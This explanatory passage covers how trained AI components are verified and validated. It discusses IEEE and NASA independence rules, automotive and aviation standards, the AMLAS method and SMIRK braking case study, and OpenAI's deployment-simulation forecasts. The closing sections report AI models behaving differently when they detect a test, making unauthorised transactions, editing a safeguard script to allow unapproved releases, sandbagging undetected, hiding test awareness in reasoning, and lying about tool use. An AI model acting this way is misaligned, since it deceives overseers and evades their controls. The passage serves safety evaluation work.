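This reasoning needs some adjustment for trained components because, as the National Academies committee notes, they have significant error rates even when everyone has done their job well. A few failures in the first test therefore do not prove that the process was poor. The team has to compare the failures with an error rate that it set beforehand and that the rest of the system can tolerate.

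### Who does the checking

People who check a system may share the assumptions of those who built it, or depend on them for money. In an earlier edition of standard 1012, IEEE (2005) defines three kinds of independence that protect against this:

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools where practical. It protects against errors that the developers overlook because they are too close to their own solution.
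- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to test, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. It protects against developers who steer the checks away from weak spots or hold back bad news.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the budget for the checks. It protects against cutting the work short by moving the money elsewhere.

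NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of its software handbook, distinguishes the same three kinds of independence. It attributes the 1999 loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter largely to software problems and a lack of thorough independent validation. One program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds to another that expected newton-seconds.

A team can have one kind of independence without the others. In the early 1990s, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, not to the Space Shuttle program's managers. But according to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, the program provided part of the office's funding, so the office was not financially independent.

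Independence also has a drawback. The US Air Force told the same committee that the further the checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. Checkers inside the developer's own company know the system better and can respond faster, but they face pressure from colleagues and may make the same mistakes as the developers.

How much checking a system needs depends on what happens if it fails. The 2004 edition of the IEEE standard illustrates this with four integrity levels. Level 1 covers software whose failure would have negligible consequences, and level 4 covers software whose failure could kill people, with nothing else in the system to mitigate it. At level 4, a hazard analysis might be a formal document that considers failures in each software module, while at level 3 it might be an informal part of a design review that considers only significant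 failures. IEEE notes that regulations and other standards generally require all three kinds of independence at level 4. The current edition still sets its requirements by integrity level.

A second scheme in the 2004 edition combines severity with likelihood. Rarity can lower an error's level, but an error that could kill someone stays at level 3 or above even if the circumstances seldom arise. An average training loss, by contrast, gives a rare hazard almost no weight.

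NASA requires independent verification and validation for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion and for some smaller missions, although projects can apply for a waiver. The checkers cannot belong to a company associated with the developer.

The data used to check a trained component also has to be independent of the developer. The National Academies committee recommends that a separate team write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. It also suggests having several teams write the requirements independently, since close agreement between them would be a sign that the requirements are right. A random sample of the developer's data would have the same gaps as the full collection, so if the developer collected no examples of buses at dusk, the test would not cover them.

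### What current rules require of trained components

Five documents cover much of this subject for cars and aircraft. Four concern road vehicles, and none of those four is legally required in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. It grades them from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people could control it. But when a trained detector misses a school bus, usually nothing has malfunctioned, because the program ran as its developers wrote it.

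ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, for example because low sun dazzles a camera. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards. They test the dangerous scenarios they know about and have to argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance on AI. SGS's *Introducing ISO/PAS 8800* (2025), a notice from a testing company, describes it as a complement to the other two. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 has separate entries for verifying and validating datasets, and one for evaluating the assurance argument. Its heading on updates lists four steps: "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment".

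According to Hawkins, developers must also trace each safety requirement for the AI to either a requirement on the wider system or a known cause of failure. They must tell the people designing the rest of the vehicle about any requirement the AI meets only in some conditions.

UL 4600 applies to a whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and the people who interact with it. It requires the developer to make a safety case and lists many hazards and mistakes that the case should address, but it sets no pass mark for performance.

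For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance turns the V-shaped development process into a W by adding a second set of steps for managing data, training the model and checking the result. Developers also have to show that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained, because converting a model to run on different hardware can change its outputs.

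| Document | Main evidence | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazard analysis, requirements traced through design to tests, code coverage | At level D, an assessor independent of the department that did the work, who may belong to the same company |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Tests of known dangerous scenarios, an argument about unknown ones, monitoring in use | The developer can decide on release without an outside assessor |
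| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Requirements for the AI, checks on datasets, test results, an assurance argument | Someone must evaluate the argument, but this can happen within the company |
| UL 4600 (2023) | A safety case for the whole product, with measures to monitor it in use | An independent assessor, who may work for the developer |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Defined operating conditions, suitable data, separate test data, evidence that the model copes with new cases | The regulator, as part of certifying the aircraft |

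A better score after retraining would be a small part of the evidence under any of these documents. The documents differ much more in who judges the evidence. An aircraft maker has to satisfy a public authority, whereas a carmaker can follow all three ISO documents with only its own employees judging the result.

### Where the fit is poor

These methods were developed for software that people write by hand. In such software, an engineer can trace the requirement to stay stopped while a stop arm is out to particular lines of code, and then to the tests of those lines. For a trained detector, the engineer can trace the requirement only as far as a set of labelled images, because no single parameter represents a stop arm.

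The National Academies committee concludes that training examples replace the written specification for each learned component. The examples are always an incomplete specification because nobody can collect every possible input, so developers have to assume that the model will behave sensibly on cases between them. A wrong label is worse than a missing example because it makes the wrong behaviour part of the specification.

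Using the training examples as the only statement of what the detector should do also weakens verification. Checking the detector against its specification then means measuring how well it fits its training data, which the training loss already measures. To avoid this, somebody has to write requirements that do not depend on the examples, like Hawkins's, and test the detector against them on other data.

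Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network. It measures how much of a program the tests have run, and for parts whose failure would be most dangerous, ISO 26262 recommends a strict version that examines each condition in each decision. This helps with handwritten code, where an untested branch may hide a fault. But a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions whatever the image shows, so one picture can run almost every line. An untrained network would get the same coverage as a trained one. Coverage can still reveal faults in the code around the network, such as the part that resizes images.

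Verification has to rely on testing because mathematical proof cannot yet replace it. Engineers can prove that some networks give the same answer when an image changes very slightly, but the committee reports that these methods cover only narrow kinds of change and do not scale to large networks. Nobody has formally defined "there is a school bus in this picture," so engineers also cannot prove that a network identifies school buses correctly.

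The committee's main suggestion is to divide the operating conditions into scenarios and set an error limit for each, so that good results in common situations can't offset bad ones in rare situations. This takes a lot of data. For example, ten types of school bus, five kinds of weather and four kinds of light make 200 scenarios. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1% in one scenario takes about 300 independent cases without an error, so all 200 would take about 60,000. Distinguishing three kinds of road as well would triple that.

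Testers also need to check whether the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The committee describes a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Testers can expose such shortcuts by changing the background while keeping the animal the same. On an ordinary test set, the same shortcuts may raise the model's score.

Some gaps remain no matter how much the developer tests. A driverless car will meet objects that were in nobody's data, and it should at least detect that they are unfamiliar. Testers can keep some unusual objects out of training to measure this ability, but they cannot know before release whether those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the car will meet. The committee found in 2025 that machine-learning components fell short of safety-critical standards because the statistical methods behind them give little weight to rare events.

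That does not rule out using them in a safe system. If the detector cannot identify something 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down so that the detector can try again from closer range. The developer then has to show that the detector's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it reports 99% confidence, it should be right 99% of the time, which testers can check.

### Whether standards reward paperwork

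Critics of safety standards complain, with some justification, that the standards reward paperwork. Much of a standard like ISO/PAS 8800 lists documents to produce at each stage, and a company could produce all of them and still build a dangerous car. The committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software accepted that reviewing only the development process "does not guarantee a quality product".

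The newer standards are also less specific about what is good enough. ISO/PAS 8800, as quoted in slides by Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, states that it cannot give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk of an AI system acceptably low. It offers principles for an argument that each project has to make for itself. This accurately reflects the state of the field, but it leaves a lot to whoever judges the argument. Under the ISO documents, that may be a colleague of the person who wrote it.

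Some of the paperwork that engineering standards require sets limits that a product can fail to meet. Waymo published no such limit for its claim of "material improvement" near school buses. A written requirement of, say, no more than one illegal pass in 100,000 encounters would have let anyone with the data check whether the improvement was enough. Writing the limit down before the test also prevents the developer from choosing it to fit the result.

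The National Academies committee on Shuttle software gave a more practical reason to review the process as well as the product: exhaustively examining a large product costs too much. The Air Force told the committee that independent checkers had found errors others would have missed, and that their presence alone made developers more careful. This was the Air Force's account of its own practice, and the committee gave no figures to support it.

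The complaint is therefore a good reason to reject a certificate that covers only the process, but not a good reason to go without written limits, which cost little compared with training a model.

### Waymo's case against relying on better AI

Waymo, which builds its own driving models, supports this view. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) argues that AI is "only as effective as the governance that evaluates it". The company continually retrains its models, then tests them in simulation and submits them to its safety framework before release. In the car, a separate validation layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

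Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that rivals including Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo because of its long head start, and that advances in AI could still provide a faster route to self-driving.

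Waymo's interest is a reason to separate two claims, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Decades of engineering practice support the claim that a better model needs independent checking. The claim that end-to-end systems are unsafe is about a particular design, and it needs evidence from tests of those systems. UL 4600 does not prescribe a design, so a rival could in principle make a safety case for an end-to-end car.

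Waymo's own checks are also not fully independent of the driving model. The company uses an AI "Critic" to find bad driving so that the driving model does not evaluate itself, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. That foundation model also produces signals that a validation layer uses to check the car's proposed paths. If it fails to recognise an unusual stop arm on a school bus, the car may drive on, the validation layer may detect no violation and the Critic may not flag the event afterwards.

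IEEE's 2004 edition allows checkers to share tools with developers when separate ones would cost too much, provided they first test whether the shared tools could hide errors. Waymo could do this by comparing the Critic's assessments with those of people who watch the same recordings, and it may well do so already. The post gives no results from such a comparison and no figures for how often the validation layer stops a dangerous path or lets one through. Recordings from the cameras on Austin's school buses were such useful evidence partly because the cameras have no connection to Waymo's model.

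## How is a safety argument built for a trained component?

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to make its own argument that an AI component is safe enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) offers a template for such an argument. Its method has six stages, each of which adds a claim and supporting evidence to the safety case. The method is intended mainly for supervised learning.

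### The six stages of AMLAS

1. **Scope.** The team works out which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the trained component. In a self-driving car, for example, the component may have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. The top claim is that the component meets these requirements in a defined environment. The safety case for the whole car has to justify the requirements themselves.
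2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns each requirement into something measurable, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 93% whatever their pose. The claim is that these figures capture what the original requirement meant. To check this, experts can review the figures, or the team can simulate a component that only just meets them and see whether the car stays safe.
3. **Data.** The team specifies what makes the data relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction faces 16,856 combinations, and the team has to justify any gaps. The claim is that the data are good enough to make a safe model possible. Data alone cannot guarantee one.
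4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models, test them, choose one and record their reasons. The claim is that they developed the model properly and that it passes their own tests.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have not seen, or prove some of its properties mathematically. The claim is that the model meets every safety requirement from the second stage.
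6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model, tests the whole system and monitors it in use. The claim is that the system stays safe despite the errors the model will make. If the argument assumes daylight, for instance, the car has to measure the light and respond when it gets too dark. The team repeats this stage for every update.

The top claim needs support from all six stages. If an assessor is 95% sure of each stage's claim, and their doubts about the claims are unrelated, they can be only about 74% sure that all six are true.

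### Why there are three sets of data

AMLAS separates development data, internal test data and verification data. Developers train and tune models on the development data, which includes the validation set, and compare candidates on the internal test data. They do not see the verification data, and nobody runs the model on that data until the developers think the model is ready for release.

The internal test data cannot replace the verification data because developers change the model in response to the internal test results. In one of the guidance's examples, a model often fails on images with bright sunlight, so the team may collect more such images and retrain the model. This is sensible, but it means the internal test data has influenced the training.

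Developers usually want data that represent normal operation, while the people who collect verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Verification data might include a car using full beam in fog on an icy road, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who know about such a case can find a model that handles it but still fails in similar ones.

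If the model fails verification, the team goes back to an earlier stage, and the next version needs new verification cases.

### Where training results enter the argument

Training results enter the safety argument at the fourth stage. Loss curves, validation scores and notes on settings can help show that the developers chose a suitable kind of model and stopped training before it began to memorise its examples, but they cannot show that the requirements are right, that the model meets them on unseen cases or that the car can cope with the model's errors.

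In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) build a safety case from two separate arguments: that the developer has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and that the probability of failure is below a fixed limit. Better training can support only the first argument. Kläs and colleagues consider good development work necessary for meeting the limit, but they do not use it as evidence that the model has met it.

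### The SMIRK safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and published the complete safety case, code and data. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, where it works as follows:

1. A radar detects an object and estimates the time to a collision. If this is less than four seconds, the system examines the latest camera image.
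2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. A "safety cage" checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. Its main part is a second network that compresses the picture and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unfamiliar, and the cage then rejects it.
4. If the cage accepts the object as a pedestrian, the car brakes at full power.

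The operating conditions are about as easy as possible: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one ("ghost braking"), and set limits on the errors that could cause them.

The simulator had eight human figures and five geometric shapes. The developers trained the network on three of the figures and tested it on two others. The verification data contained the remaining three: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers from the company Infotiv, who had taken no part in developing the model, led the verification.

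| Requirement | Limit | Internal test, network alone | Internal test, with cage | Verification, network alone | Verification, with cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
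| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, but with the cage it met all four limits. Borg and colleagues reported that all requirements were met in the independent verification.

The cage also had a side effect. In the internal test, it had raised the number of misses within 50 metres only from 173 to 193, but on the verification data it raised them from 165 to 2,927. According to the published counts, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were images of the construction worker. The cage apparently rejected these images because the training data contained nobody similar.

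All the extra misses were within 50 metres, and each figure appeared in the same set of scenes. The counts therefore imply a miss rate of a little over 8% for the construction worker at that range, which is above the 7% limit that the component met on average. Borg and colleagues checked children separately, calling them the most troublesome group, and found that the limits held for them, but did not comment on the construction worker.

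The limit for five-frame sequences is also inconsistent. The paper's requirements state that 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss, so only 1% may fail. The results use a 3% limit without explanation. The final failure rate of 2.3% meets only the 3% limit.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. The car started braking in time to pass every test but hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before the collision. That collision may have been unavoidable, but SMIRK was required to start braking when a collision was imminent, so a car could pass verification and hit someone without slowing much.

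The verification was only partly independent. Infotiv belonged to the same research project as the developers, and one simulator produced all the data. The 208,884 verification images came from fewer than 1,900 short scenes, so they amounted to far fewer independent cases. Three of the paper's authors, all from the two organisations that had developed the model, decided whether the system had passed two of the final tests.

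Borg and colleagues acknowledge many other limits and warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenery hardly varies apart from the clouds. Objects appear only if someone has scripted them, so the network got little training in telling people from other objects. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The cage is so unreliable within 10 metres that the team switched it off there.

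The component also struggled to detect pedestrians at the edge of the camera's view. With the cage, it missed them in 226 of 1,031 images, about 22%. Even for a system this simple, the safety case needed 34 items of evidence.

### From test results to a claim about use

SMIRK's miss rate of 3.2% describes a test in which each of three figures supplied about a third of the images. To claim anything about real use, a team has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use this formula:

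λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

Here λ is the overall probability of failure, each w is the share of use that takes place in one condition, and the matching λ is the probability of failure in that condition. An example with three conditions shows how much the weights matter:

| Condition | Share of use | Probability of failure | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
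| Night | 9% | 0.0001 | 0.000009 |
| Night with heavy rain | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| All | 100% | | 0.000118 |

Halving the failures in daylight lowers the total by about 4%, while halving them on rainy nights lowers it by about 42%. Even if the model doesn't change, the total goes up by about 85% when rainy nights rise from 1% to 2% of use and daylight falls by one percentage point.

Rainy nights are also the hardest condition to measure. A random sample of 1,000 cases would include about ten from rainy nights. Even if the model got all ten right, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability there would be 26%, which alone would add 0.0026 to the total. Testers therefore need to collect extra cases from rare conditions and use the weights to correct for the oversampling.

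By the same calculation, SMIRK's miss rate depends on how many of the pedestrians are construction workers. Within 50 metres, the component missed a little over 8% of images of the construction worker and about 0.5% of images of the other two figures. If one pedestrian in twenty is a construction worker, the weighted miss rate is about 0.9%. Beside a building site, where nine in ten might be construction workers, the rate is about 7.5%, which is over the limit.

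Dong and colleagues apply the formula to much finer conditions. They divide all possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often each cell occurs in use, and test the model on random variations within each cell. In one demonstration, they divided a square of input points into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' failure probabilities was 0.30%, and the average weighted by use was 0.49%.

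This method has a weakness when a cell contains no data. Dong and colleagues then treat the model's most common answer in that cell as correct, assuming that the model does better than guessing. A model that is wrong throughout the cell would therefore get a perfect score there. This may help explain why the same model's error rate on an ordinary test was much higher, at 1.8%.

The weights also need evidence. Dong and colleagues estimate them from an existing dataset but warn that such datasets often don't reflect real use, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples for each category. In their form of safety case, the team has to justify an assumption like this as a separate claim.

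Kläs and colleagues allow for two further differences between tests and use. In their example, a detector may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning, and the team wants to be 99.99% confident of this. The detector must therefore have fewer than 149 such misses in 100,000 test images. That figure assumes every label is correct and cars use the detector only on German roads, which the test images represent.

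Suppose cars use the detector outside its intended conditions 0.05% of the time. Nobody can test every situation there, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails in them, which leaves an allowance of 0.15% for failures within the intended conditions. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, each could hide another miss, which lowers the allowance to 0.05%. The detector may then miss only about 25 of the 100,000 images. A monitor that catches at least 30% of the misses during driving would raise the allowance from 0.05% to 0.11%.

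### Looking for evidence against the claim

Critics object that people who write safety cases set out to show that a system is safe, so they look for supporting evidence and may overlook evidence against it (confirmation bias).

Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, is a well-known example. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe (*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, 2013).

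According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the Haddon-Cave Review found that the Nimrod's recent safety case had taken almost four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. The review concluded that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and that a competent one would have prevented the accident. One reason, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, was that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

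Thirty years of flying was evidence that the aircraft was safe, but, like Waymo's mileage, it could not rule out a rare and catastrophic fault. The safety case should have tested the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Developers can make the same mistake with a retrained model if its improvement convinces them it is safe before they write the safety case.

Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. The review also blamed incompetence and cynicism. According to Aerossurance, the other common faults it found in military safety cases included excessive length, too little attention to major hazards, and routine outsourcing to consultants who might never have examined the aircraft. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* says people may also accept a safety case because it is long and because dedicated, honest people worked hard on it.

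One remedy is to write counterarguments into the safety case. For each claim, someone has to state how it could be false, and the team has to answer with evidence. For example, a critic of the claim that SMIRK misses at most 7% of nearby pedestrians might object that this is an average, and that the rate could be much higher for one kind of person. To answer, the team would have to count the misses for each pedestrian figure, and it would find the problem with the construction worker.

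The team could then change the cage, keep SMIRK away from places where construction workers are likely to be, or argue that an 8% miss rate for them is tolerable. If the team retrained the cage on images of construction workers, it would need a different kind of figure to test whether the cage still rejected people missing from its training images.

AMLAS already includes part of this remedy. It instructs verifiers to look for failures and requires teams to state their assumptions and log the errors they expect. But its templates mainly arrange the evidence that supports each claim, so a team that wants counterarguments has to add them.

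Independent review is the other main remedy, though the Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* says that the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Reviewers need the raw results as well as the finished argument, and the authority to withhold approval. They also need to think critically about what they are told. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls recommending that people use PowerPoint less because it leads an audience to watch rather than think.

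Like a passed test, a favourable review is weak evidence if the reviewers would probably have missed a serious flaw. Teams can estimate how much their reviewers miss. For two of SMIRK's documents, reviewers first worked separately, and the team used the overlap between their findings to estimate how many problems remained. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, there are about 30 in total, of which the two have found 25. This works only if the reviewers search independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, as people who all expect a system to be safe may do, the estimate will be too low.

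## Can a general-purpose model be validated?

SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, had one task, one kind of road and four numerical limits to meet. A general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT has no such boundaries. People use the same model to discuss their health, draft contracts and write software, and many also let it carry out tasks on a computer as an agent. Validation checks a system for a specific intended use, so nobody can validate such a model for everything people might do with it. Developers and outside testers can still check narrower claims.

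### What makes it difficult

SMIRK's developers could weight their test results by how often each kind of pedestrian appears, but a chatbot's developer can't list every situation the model will be used in, let alone know how common each one is. The mix of situations also changes as the model improves, because people give harder tasks to a more capable model. And some users look for requests that make it fail, so a failure that is rare in a random sample may be easy to produce on purpose.

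Few of the requirements for a general-purpose model are measurable. SMIRK, by contrast, had to detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. OpenAI grades misbehaviour by its coding agents on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". The description is sensible, but people will disagree about particular cases, and OpenAI relies on another AI model to apply it.

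A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary conversations but never when it detects a test, and it detects 99% of test prompts. The test will then show a failure rate of 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate in ordinary conversations.

### Claims narrow enough to check

A company can validate one product instead of the whole model. Suppose an insurer uses a language model only to sort incoming letters into six categories. The possible answers form a closed list, staff can label a sample of real letters, and the insurer can set an error limit for each category. The methods that work for a sepsis predictor also work here, as long as the insurer keeps using the same version of the model. The result would not apply to the same model used as a tutor.

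The claim can also concern the software around the model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of tests, and in 4.3% when it had a written policy on when to ask for approval. If the payment software refuses any transfer that a person has not approved, engineers can test that rule without having to predict the model's behaviour. They must also make sure that the model cannot change the rule. In one simulated task, a safeguard allowed new software to go live only from an approved branch of the code, and Astra edited the script to make an exception.

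A developer may be able to argue that a weak model lacks the ability to do serious harm. OpenAI can't argue this about Astra's hacking skills, because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, can deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, which makes a low score for any other dangerous ability harder to trust.

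Finally, a developer can claim that a model misbehaves at most a certain number of times in a defined set of uses, such as a month of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In 2026, OpenAI published a method for predicting such rates before release.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

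1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grading model checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags becomes the forecast.
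5. After the release, the same grading model checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 200,000 each were with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, programming agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the results do not cover those uses.

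The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use.

The team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding whether to release the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

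### How good the forecasts were

The best-known result compares how well deployment simulation and OpenAI's existing method predicted whether a problem would become more or less common. The existing method was to test each model on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods could make predictions for nine types of forbidden content. Across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the existing method did so in seven (54%).

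This is encouraging, but 13 cases are few, and only four of them concern GPT-5.4. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the method predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. When small changes count as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

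Predicting exact rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Some of the results for GPT-5.4 were much further off:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
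|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools about three times as often as its predecessor. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behavior by a factor of 21. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's actual rate would have expected calculator hacking to fall to a sixth of its former level, but it more than tripled.

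Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by clearly more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a safety claim. A developer with a limit of 20 cases per 100,000 would have passed GPT-5.4 on emotional reliance based on the forecast of 10.6, but the real rate was 32.1.

Williams and colleagues trace the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as in how tools respond, rather than to changes in what users ask. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. They have since corrected what they suspect was the main difference. As with any fix, a new round of forecasts is needed to show whether it worked.

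The team had also predicted that its simulation would beat the simplest forecast, that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The results did not support this. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. It was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. Developers most need to know about the large changes, but nobody knows before the release which rates will change that much.

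### New and rare problems

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the team later simulated that model's release, the automated audit found the behaviour, so the method could have revealed it in advance. But this is a single example of a fairly common problem, and the researchers already knew about it.

The prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. The audit of real conversations found none. This result depends on the audit catching any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Even if it does, a behaviour just below the once-in-35,000 rate could occur almost 2,900 times a day in a service that produces 100 million replies a day.

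OpenAI does not expect the method to measure problems that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure much rarer than that would probably not appear in the simulation, so tests that deliberately provoke such failures are still needed. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it cannot show how a problem might build up as a person responds to the new model over many messages.

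### Whether the model recognised the test

Real conversations should be harder to recognise as tests than prompts written by researchers. To check this, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test or was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it.

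| | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The separate copy classified it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning considered grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The separate copy seemed to rely on obvious clues in the ordinary tests, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. On all three measures, the simulation was much closer to real use than the ordinary tests were.

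The result may not hold for newer models or other tasks. OpenAI later replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra, using another model to simulate the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI cautions that the last figure is not directly comparable because several different models did the original work. It gives more weight to a trial in which Sol was shown pairs of transcripts and had to pick the real one. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But that trial measured only Sol's ability to tell them apart, and Astra may be better at doing so.

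A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to its thinking. When researchers told models to follow rules about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases of moderate length and Sol in 16.1%. A model with Astra's level of control could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### How independent the evidence is

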